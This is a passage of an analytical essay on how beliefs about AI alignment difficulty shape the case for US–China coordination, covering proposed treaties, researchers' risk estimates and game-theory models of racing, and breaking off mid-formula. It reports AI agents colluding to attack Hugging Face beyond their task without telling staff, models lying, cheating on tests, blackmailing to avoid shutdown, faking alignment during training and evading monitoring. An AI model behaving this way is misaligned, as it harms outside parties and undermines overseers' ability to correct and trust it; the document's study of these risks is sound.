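# How beliefs about alignment difficulty change the case for global AI coordination

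## Background: the alignment problem, the AI race and the forms an agreement could take

Alignment is the work of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue what its developers intend, including when the system is very capable and nobody is watching it. International coordination on AI covers the agreements states might make about how to build the most capable systems, how fast, and whether to build them at all. People's views on coordination often follow from their views on alignment. Those who expect alignment to be easy tend to see a treaty limiting AI as a burdensome response to a problem that engineers will solve anyway, while those who expect it to take decades tend to think that only a treaty would be enough.

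Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it, though the leading companies are trying to. Compute means the specialised chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI.

### Alignment and loss of control

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training automatically sets hundreds of billions of numerical values, called weights, and nobody knows how to adjust them by hand to give the system a chosen goal (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). Instead, developers reward behaviour they like. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes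 two ways this goes wrong. First, the reward is only a stand-in for what the developer wants, and a capable system may find a way to collect it without doing the job. Second, training rewards what a system does, whatever its reasons, so systems with very different goals can behave equally well in training and then act differently later. Tests can miss these problems because frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently when they can.

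In the summer of 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, to work separately on a very hard cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another on a hidden message board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts openly shared AI models, to get a better score. The agents often recognised that breaking into outside companies had nothing to do with their assignment, but most carried on. A handful considered alerting OpenAI's staff, but none did. The account may be incomplete, because the outside investigators examined a narrow slice of the episode and relied on AI tools that made mistakes. Still, it is clear enough that capable systems worked hard together at something their developers did not intend.

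Loss of control is a worse condition, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct them. The Hugging Face attack fell short of that, as it did little economic damage and OpenAI afterwards paused training and began hardening its safeguards. Dario Amodei, who heads the rival developer Anthropic, worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. With superintelligence the concern becomes more general. Rendall and colleagues point out that almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off, so a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it running. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research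 Institute (MIRI), among the most pessimistic in the field, write in *The Problem* (2024) that they expect building superintelligence with anything like present methods to cause human extinction, though many others put the risk far lower.

Even AI that obeys may be bad for the world, because alignment, as defined here, leaves open whose intentions the system serves. If a government ordered an AI system to find and silence every dissident in the country, and the system did so, the outcome would be terrible even though alignment had succeeded. Rendall and colleagues expect states and their leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests, and think that competition for power could end in catastrophe even with aligned systems. Scher and colleagues, whose main fear is misalignment, add that if a private company built an aligned superintelligence under present conditions, between one and ten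 people might control it. This danger is called power concentration, meaning that a few people, firms or states gain lasting control over everyone else. Progress on alignment does not reduce it and may increase it, since a tool that reliably obeys is more useful to anyone who wants to dominate.

### Why companies and states race

In late 2026, a handful of American companies build most frontier AI. Connor Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, treats Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as the top four. Meta competes with them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts China around seven months behind the United States. Many Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

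Much of the pressure on the companies is financial. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although OpenAI has postponed its offering while it works on safety. AI stocks fell in the week when company heads called for a slowdown. Both Martin and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describe the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer everyone slowing down to everyone racing, but it does best if it races while the others slow down and worst if it slows down while they race, so each one races whatever it expects the others to do.

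Governments face the same problem with higher stakes. Some strategists believe that the first country to build AI matching the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks could then dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build such AI first, and that President Trump insists America will stay ahead. They doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, America's haste could provoke China into racing.

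Within one country, a legislature can end the companies' dilemma by imposing the same rule on all of them. No such authority exists above states, and a US law does not bind laboratories in China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They estimated that a pact between the two countries, if not enforced elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust that others are doing the same, so an agreement could depend on whether each side can check the other's compliance.

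Proposals for verifying an agreement usually focus on compute. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can track ideas.

### A ladder of agreements

Proposed agreements range from a line of communication between capitals to a world monopoly on frontier AI development. It helps to arrange them as a ladder, with higher rungs generally requiring states to give up more freedom and let inspectors see more.

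Information sharing and incident channels are the least demanding forms of agreement. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to the Chinese state news agency's *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026). Such an arrangement forbids nothing and needs no inspectors, so each side learns only what the other chooses to tell it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name is likely to mislead, because Trump and Xi had simply agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

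Common standards go further by forbidding particular uses of AI, or the release of systems that fail an agreed test, but otherwise leave developers free to build as fast as they like. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. *Governance by Design* (2026) describes it as a set of general principles that each party applies through its own law. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety. Putting it into practice is harder* (2026) reports more demanding suggestions from Amodei, including a ban on using AI to produce biological weapons and a shared regime for testing models before release, perhaps under a global standards body. Testing requires access to the finished model, and a ban on uses requires somebody to monitor what people do with it. Neither requires information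 about how the developer trained the model or what it plans to train next.

A coordinated slowdown, or pacing, requires verification because it forbids progress above an agreed speed. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies would be open about everything except their model weights, Axios' *First look* reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors might visit data centres to count the chips, or rerun a computation to confirm that it was what its owner had declared. These checks would have to work against governments that might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

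A halt forbids any further rise in frontier capabilities and sets no date for resuming. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted one in detail. They measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is prohibited. DeepSeek's R1 model, at about 4 × 10^24, would already be over the line.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the run.
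- Below 10^22 FLOP, no permission is necessary.

Under the draft, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, outside a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips inside. These rules would not be enough for long, because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it unmonitored. The draft therefore also prohibits research that leads towards superintelligence, and states would check compliance through interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. This is the most intrusive part of the scheme, and Scher and colleagues admit to disliking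 it. Without this ban, the ceiling on compute would only slow AI development. Finke observes that AI would keep improving through better data and algorithms even if the limit were below the amount of compute that developers commonly use.

The last option is a single international project. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that one jointly run institution develop advanced AI and that everyone else be required to stop. Outside the institution, the prohibition and the checks would resemble those of a halt. Inside it, frontier work would continue, and the member states would need enough access to be sure that none of them was stealing the results or steering the project. Allowing this work makes the option less strict than a halt, but it carries a risk that a halt does not, because an institution with the world's only frontier systems could become very powerful. Other proposals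 for a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, are less ambitious. Some of those in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would only give researchers shared computing resources, in a laboratory that works alongside commercial ones and places no restrictions on them.

### From the pause letter to the autumn of 2026

The idea of stopping AI development reached a wide public in March 2023 through an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which more than 31,000 people have now signed. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The laboratories did not pause. Amodei has since written that a pause made little sense then,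 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning dangerous ones. In 2025 the institute began gathering signatures, more than 134,000 so far, for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. In late July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means of slowing down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September Amodei proposed pacing frontier AI development, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day.

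Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that the race was dangerous but asked why the industry should police itself, and pointed out that the company proposing to slow the race was winning it. Presidents Trump and Xi also showed little interest in a slowdown. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported experts' doubts a week before the two met. The meeting produced the dialogue and the incident channel.

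By the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading companies were asking for a slowdown, MIRI wanted a halt, and the two governments that matter most had agreed to talk. These positions differ partly because of different beliefs about how hard alignment is. It may be easy enough that ordinary commercial effort will solve it. It may be moderately hard and need some extra years of work on advanced models. Or it may be so hard that it needs decades of work or new science, or that developers can't confirm they have succeeded before they have to rely on the result. Which rungs of the ladder are justified in each case?

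## What it means for alignment to be easy, moderate or hard

Two people who both call alignment hard may agree on little else. One may think the research will take thirty years, while the other thinks researchers could finish in two but that no company would pay to use the result. The word "difficulty" covers at least five quantities:

- the chance of catastrophe if developers keep making roughly today's effort
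- the time researchers need to find a solution
- the extra cost of a safe system over an unsafe one, in money, speed or lost abilities
- whether failures show up early enough for people to fix them
- whether methods that work on weaker systems carry over to stronger ones.

The chance of catastrophe depends on the other four, and also on how hard people try. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 7% if states cooperate and use around ten years for safety work, and at 75% if developers make almost no dedicated effort. Both estimates are based on the same person's beliefs about the technical problem. An estimate of AI risk therefore means little unless we know how much effort it is based on. Someone might even cite a low estimate as a reason against an international agreement when the risk is only that low if there is such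 an agreement.

Alignment can also be easy on one of these quantities and hard on another. Suppose a developer can reliably prevent harm by having people and a slower, trusted AI check every action of a powerful system, but this triples the running cost. The research is finished and failures are easy to see, yet the cost is a serious obstacle for any company whose rivals skip the checks. Now suppose a training method costs almost nothing and has worked on every system so far, but nobody can tell whether it will work on a system that understands its job better than the people inspecting it. Alignment then looks easy in cost and time, but getting the method to carry over to such a system may turn out to be very hard. An agreement that made every developer run the expensive checks would largely solve the first problem, while in the second case an agreement could only give researchers more time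 to find out whether the method works.

### Two attempts at a scale

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods were largely sufficient for alignment. These were mainly reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers like those they rate highly, and constitutional AI, in which an AI system does much of the rating according to written principles. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe was plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people could not control a system more capable than themselves, so nobody should build one.

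In 2023 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, proposed a policy for each scenario. If alignment was about as hard as in the pessimistic scenario, the company thought the right response might be to halt AI progress while researchers worked on safety. It also warned that the most pessimistic worlds might look just like optimistic ones until very powerful systems existed, so it concluded that it should assume it might be in a pessimistic world until it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

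Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, then drew the range as a graph marked with feats of engineering and mathematics. Building a steam engine was near the easy end, followed by the Apollo moon programme and then by solving P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. In July 2023, Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* expanded this into ten levels, each defined by the least sophisticated technique that would be enough to align AI capable of transforming the world.

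| Level | What would be enough | What weaker techniques would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Ordinary training on good behaviour, with human or AI feedback | Little, if developers are careful |
| 4–5 | AI systems that help people check work they could not judge alone, and help improve the checking | Systems that learn to please their human checkers instead of doing the job |
| 6 | Checks that also read the system's internal workings | Systems that pass every outside test and are still deceptive |
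| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain | Systems that learn to defeat the internal checks too |
| 8 | A theory, worked out beforehand, of how systems will behave | Abilities that jump too suddenly for safe experiments |
| 9–10 | A different kind of AI, or nothing at all | Failures that no change to present methods can prevent |

Roughly, levels 1 to 3 are easy, 4 to 7 are moderate and 8 to 10 are hard. The match is loose because the scale measures which technique is needed, not how long it would take to develop or how much it would cost to use. Sammy Martin acknowledges that reading a system's internal workings could be technically easier than some methods he places below it. If so, a level 6 problem might take two years or twenty. He also suspects that the jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8 are especially large.

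The level can also rise as AI improves. He thought that GPT-4 needed techniques at level 2 or 3 in 2023, about what developers were using, but that a successor might need level 5. On this view, developers can solve alignment for one generation of models and then fall behind with the next.

How hard alignment is depends heavily on how capable the aligned system must be. Sammy Martin distinguishes a technique that works on any system, however intelligent, from one that works on systems just powerful enough to reduce the remaining danger, perhaps by doing alignment research themselves. People who have the second kind of technique in mind will naturally call alignment easier, even if they agree with everyone else about superintelligence.

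### Where researchers stood in 2025 and 2026

MIRI's view is at the hard end. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that developers were not on track to solve alignment before they built superintelligence, and that the world might need to wait decades. Part of their argument is that developers have failed at easier problems. The models of 2025 lied to users, cheated on tasks and gave in to jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions), none of which developers want. The harder problems will probably appear only in much more capable systems, when people may be unable to recover from a mistake.

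Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, considered many of the same failures but is much more hopeful. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, recalls that several models from early 2025 cheated on tests and lied, and that most were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. This made him nervous enough to write an internal memo. Anthropic measures alignment by having one AI system put another into a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, while a third judges its behaviour. By this measure, the company's September 2025 model was a lot more aligned than its models from May, and its November model was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Fairly simple additions to Anthropic's training had cut one kind of misbehaviour, which included the blackmail, to almost zero. Leike calls the measure very imperfect, but thinks that models' awareness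 of being tested explains only a small part of the improvement.

Leike also accepts that nobody knows how to align superintelligence, and describes the work so far as being on "easy mode" because people can still understand what the models produce. He is optimistic because he sets a lower target. In his view, researchers only need to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, and this system can then work on superintelligence. A reader of the essay objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. Many copies of one model, or of a few closely related models, would tend to make the same mistakes, and no independent group would be there to notice. If that is right, automated research could produce a lot of work that looks sound but shares a hidden flaw.

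Some people are more optimistic than Leike. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, since AI improves smoothly and no single new model will be far enough ahead to take over. His view therefore depends heavily on failures showing up early. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress.

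Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agrees with the optimists about the models of 2025. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most of them "pretty well aligned". But he thinks researchers had met only the easy versions of the problem. People could still check the models' work directly, and the misaligned models they had caught were easy to catch because they often wrote their bad intentions into their visible reasoning. Hubinger expected later models to hide their intentions better.

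The danger that worries him most comes from training AI on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. He describes it in steps:

1. Success at these tasks rewards gathering money and influence, so training favours systems that seek them.
2. With enough of this training, a system may become a consistent agent with long-term goals of its own.
3. Such a system has a reason to act aligned during training, because otherwise its developers would change its goals.
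4. Once it is acting, rewards for good results no longer correct the goals underneath, which can be almost anything.

At the start of 2024 Hubinger gave this a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. He gave 10–15% to the danger that training brings out a misaligned character the model has picked up from human writing, and 5–10% to the danger that a model becomes misaligned simply by learning to predict text. By November 2025 he had cut the last figure to 1–5%, because the problem had not appeared in larger models. He had much less evidence about training on long real-world tasks, because developers had not yet done much of it. He thinks alignment could well be as hard as the Apollo programme, and somewhat doubts that it is as hard as P versus NP.

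Others hold the moderate view that alignment is solvable but developers are not solving it fast enough. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable, but too slowly for the rising stakes. He disagrees with those who think current alignment is good enough to let an automated researcher solve the rest of the problem, and expects progress to take many rounds of experiment. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

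The broadest evidence of opinion is older. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisation's 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers found a median estimate of 5% for human extinction or something similar, with one wording of the question producing 10%. It is difficult to learn much about alignment from this. A respondent might answer 5% because alignment seems easy, or because superintelligence seems unlikely to arrive soon, and in any case the survey predates most of the evidence that people now argue about. The better-known individual estimates also measure different things:

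| Whose estimate | Date | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple, reported by Transformer | January 2026 | Human extinction caused by AI, with no further progress on alignment | 5–8% |
| Greenblatt | October 2025 | AI takeover, from strong international cooperation to almost no safety effort | 7–75% |
| Amodei, reported by Scher and colleagues | 2023 and 2025 | Something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation | 10–25% |
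| Hubinger | Early 2024 | Catastrophe from training AI on long real-world tasks | 20–25% |
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2023 | Extinction or a similarly bad outcome | 5% (median) |

Amodei's figure could include disasters in which AI does exactly what a malicious person tells it to. Dalrymple's leaves out any catastrophe that people survive. So the table doesn't show that Amodei thinks alignment is several times harder than Dalrymple does.

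### The evidence of 2026

Amodei thinks it would be a mistake to treat the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure, because Anthropic and others had seen similar but milder incidents. He wants every frontier developer to act as if it had happened to them. A source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the attack started a broader change in how the laboratories think about building larger models safely.

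An optimist like Garriga-Alonso could reply that this is how learning from mistakes is supposed to work, since the damage was small and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. On MIRI's reasoning, the incident is one more failure at a problem much easier than aligning superintelligence. I think the incident affects Barak's position most directly. In March he said that perhaps the most important good news in AI safety was that models showed little scheming or collusion, because this meant developers could use models to monitor one another. The agents in the incident colluded, and none alerted OpenAI. This weakens Barak's hope, though it may survive because the agents had not been assigned to monitor each other.

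*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents were weakening, some faster than expected. This matters for Leike's and Garriga-Alonso's optimism, which depends on failures showing up early enough to fix. It also fits Hubinger's expectation that the easy conditions of 2025 would not last. An optimist can still point out that people noticed the decline while there was time to develop other kinds of oversight, but a pessimist will doubt that these can be ready before the old methods stop working.

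Evidence from inside the companies is more alarming but harder to assess. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, which fits a moderate view. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the hardest safety work is still ahead, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests.

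These sources are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist, but they have seen models that outsiders have not. Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, has also said on the record that employees are more concerned the more senior they are (Fortune, 2026).

### Why the same evidence moves people differently

Marks also said that researchers have no reliable way to align AI, only methods that can "nudge" it towards better behaviour. Eight months earlier, Leike had called simple interventions "very effective" at steering models. Both think training can change how a model behaves, but they disagree about whether the change will last when the model becomes more capable or is used in situations its training did not cover.

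A low rate of misbehaviour does not by itself show whether alignment is easy, moderate or hard. Sammy Martin points out that a technique too weak for the real problem will still make a system look aligned in the short term. The rate may fall because the models have improved or because they have become better at avoiding what the tests detect.

Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, both start out thinking alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. They agree that if it is easy, there is a 90% chance that a year's models will behave well and a 10% chance of a serious incident. Ana thinks that if alignment is hard, the chance of good behaviour is only 30%. Ben puts it at 80%, because he shares Anthropic's old worry that hard alignment may look easy until late.

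| | Ana's belief that alignment is hard | Ben's belief that alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After a year of good behaviour | 25% | 47% |
| After a serious incident the next year | 70% | 64% |

The good year reassures Ana a great deal and Ben hardly at all, though neither is reasoning badly. But the incident changes Ana's view much more than Ben's. Anyone who took the well-behaved models of 2025 as strong evidence that alignment was easy should, by the same reasoning, take a serious failure as strong evidence that it is not. A pessimist who learns little from good behaviour, because models would also behave well if alignment were hard, cannot then treat each incident as decisive.

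Real incidents are harder to interpret because people disagree about what caused them. If the Hugging Face attack came from an unusual mistake in how OpenAI set up one test, it could easily have happened even if alignment is easy, so it should not change anyone's mind much. If it came from the way every frontier company trains its models, it should change people's minds far more. Companies also judge their own systems differently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of a new model on safety grounds in August, while Anthropic said that its own most capable models would need no pause if the right safeguards were followed. They were assessing different models, so both may have been right.

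Some experiments could change the views of both optimists and pessimists. Hubinger recommends deliberately building models with known faults, called model organisms, and testing whether alignment methods can find and remove the faults. Because the researchers planted the faults, they know whether a method has worked. Repeated success on carefully hidden faults should reassure pessimists more than another year of good behaviour. Optimists should worry if the methods repeatedly fail, even without a public incident. The experiments cannot fully answer the question about superintelligence, because the models they use are weaker than the systems people fear.

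Even if everyone agreed about the evidence, they would not all agree about what to do. Someone could accept the optimists' estimate of the danger and still want a treaty. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. By that standard, Dalrymple's 5–8% is still enormous. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell believes that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because their systems would have to become millions of times safer to meet the standards we apply to nuclear reactors.

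## How the level of risk changes the incentive to race or hold back

A government that comes to believe alignment is hard might slow down, because its own AI system could destroy it. It might instead speed up, because a rival's system could destroy it just as easily and it trusts its own engineers more than the rival's. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help explain which response to expect.

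### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

People who favour racing usually see the same prisoner's dilemma between countries as between companies. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) assign payoffs to this dilemma for two countries, though they reject it as a description of the real race. Each country scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each country scores higher by racing, whatever the other does. A promise to hold back therefore does not help much, because each country would gain by breaking it.

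In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each does best by hunting whatever the other hunts. The game therefore has two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither hunter would gain by switching alone: both hunt the stag, or both hunt rabbits. Both prefer the stag, but they may end up with rabbits because each doubts that the other will hunt the stag.

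The two games differ in what a player would do if it were certain that its rival would hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma it would race, and in a stag hunt it would hold back too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so". Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If the two men meant what they said, they have the preferences of stag hunters, though they risked nothing by saying it, since nobody was offering them such a pause.

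*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar argument about states. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. The paper argues that, under these assumptions, a race would make war between great powers and loss of control more likely, so a state should prefer to cooperate if it can trust the other side to do the same.

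### The same race at high and low risk

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, gives an example of how high risk can turn the race into a stag hunt. Suppose there is a 50% chance of human extinction if your country rushes and builds superintelligence first. If the rival country builds it first, the chance is 60%, because you think its safety work is worse. If neither country rushes, the chance is 10%.

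Your best choice also depends on how much you care about who wins. The following values are illustrative additions to Carlsmith's example. Extinction is worth 0 to you, a world led by your own country is worth 1, and a world led by the rival is worth x, which is between 0 and 1. If neither country rushes, they share influence, which is worth the average of the last two values, (1 + x)/2.

First, suppose the rival holds back. If you rush, you have a 50% chance of getting 1, which is worth 0.5. If you also hold back, you have a 90% chance of the shared world, which is worth 0.45 × (1 + x). Holding back is better when x is more than about 0.11, so you would hold back unless you thought living under your rival's leadership was barely better than everybody dying.

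If the rival rushes, holding back is worth 0.4x to you. Rushing too, with an even chance of winning, is worth 0.25 + 0.2x, which is always more. So you rush if the rival rushes and hold back if it holds back, as in a stag hunt.

The result changes if alignment is fairly easy. Suppose instead that the chance of extinction is 5% if you rush and win, 6% if the rival does, and 3% if neither of you rushes. Against a slow rival, rushing is worth 0.95 and holding back is worth 0.485 × (1 + x). Holding back is better only when x is more than about 0.96, so unless you hardly care who wins, you rush, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

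The table shows what each outcome is worth to you when x is 0.5.

| Outcome | High risk (50%, 60%, 10%) | Low risk (5%, 6%, 3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.675 | 0.728 |
| You rush alone | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| The rival rushes alone | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| Both rush | 0.35 | 0.71 |

The low-risk column helps to explain why people who think alignment is easy see little point in a treaty. Even a perfectly enforced treaty would raise the value of the outcome only from 0.71 to 0.728, and either country could gain about 0.22 by cheating. In the high-risk column, the treaty nearly doubles the value of the outcome, and cheating would leave a country worse off.

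Even at high risk, holding back is your best choice only if you think the rival is likely enough to hold back too. With x at 0.5, that likelihood must be at least 46%. If you dread the rival's leadership more, and x is 0.2, it must be at least 84%. Two governments could therefore agree completely about the danger of AI and still race, because each thinks the other's rule would be awful.

Carlsmith also mentions a case in which the only sensible choice is to hold back, which could arise if a second rushing project adds to the danger from the first. Suppose the two projects fail independently and either failure would kill everyone. If both countries rush, people survive only if both projects succeed, which has a 20% chance (0.5 × 0.4). With x at 0.5, rushing against a rushing rival is then worth 0.15, and staying out is worth 0.2. But if the first superintelligence would shut down the second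 project, only the winner's mistakes matter and the game is a stag hunt again.

### How much danger it takes

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, gives a formula for when the AI race becomes a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best to hold back if the other does. W is the gain from winning and D is the loss from doom, both compared with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. If your rival pauses, racing alone is worthwhile only while the chance of success times W exceeds the chance of doom times D. The race therefore becomes a stag hunt once the chance of doom passes W/(W + D). This threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

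Most people would probably say that extinction is far worse than winning is good, which makes the threshold low. But a reader of the post pointed out that getting superintelligence soon could let a leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who thought this way might value winning about as much as he feared doom, and then the threshold would be 50%. So a country and its leader can face different games even when the belief about alignment is the same.

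Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, reached a similar result for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in most or all economically and militarily important thinking. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. When the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of going faster, both speed up. When the risks are larger, they may still speed up, but cooperation also becomes stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that accounting for existential risk that builds up over time can create the conditions for the United States and China to cooperate.

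Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add the size of each country's lead. In their model a country can pause, which is perfectly safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. They measure the cost of losing control against the benefit of winning safely. If the two countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas give these results:

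- If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both countries race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt.
- Above 8.9 times, each country pauses whatever the other does.

A lead changes how worried each country must be before it will pause. If one country would have a 73% chance of winning when both race, it is willing to pause alongside its rival once the harm from losing control is about 0.4 times the benefit of winning. The country behind needs the harm to be about 2.8 times the benefit, because caution would probably leave it the loser. Between those two levels, the country behind races whatever the leader does, so the leader races too. A leader pauses alone only if it is further ahead. With a 90% chance of winning, for example, it pauses while its rival races to overtake it if the harm is between about 1 and 3.7 times the benefit. If this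 is right, China might need to be much more worried than the United States before it would pause.

The incentive to race also depends on how much better off the winner would be than the loser. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, the lowest threshold for equal countries would fall from 1.6 to about 0.8. Someone who thinks alignment is only moderately hard, but doubts that the first superintelligence would dominate the world, might therefore have as much reason to hold back as someone who is much more pessimistic about alignment. Nobody can measure these quantities well, so the thresholds are more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting what governments will do.

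### When safety research is also moving

In all these examples, players choose once and the risk stays fixed. In reality, they can change speed, and researchers keep learning how to make AI safer. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) therefore model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). The capability frontier is the more advanced firm's capability level. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

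There is no chance of disaster while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is some chance each year, called the hazard, of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard stays the same or rises as the frontier gets further ahead of safety. A year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits at rate α (alpha) and lowers its rival's at the smaller rate β (beta).

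Imagine that both firms are level and exactly at the safety threshold. They could pace, which means developing at speed g so that they never pass the threshold. Their profits then grow at g(α − β) a year without any risk. If they discount future profits at rate r, each dollar of current yearly profit gives the firm a total value of

1 / (r − g(α − β)).

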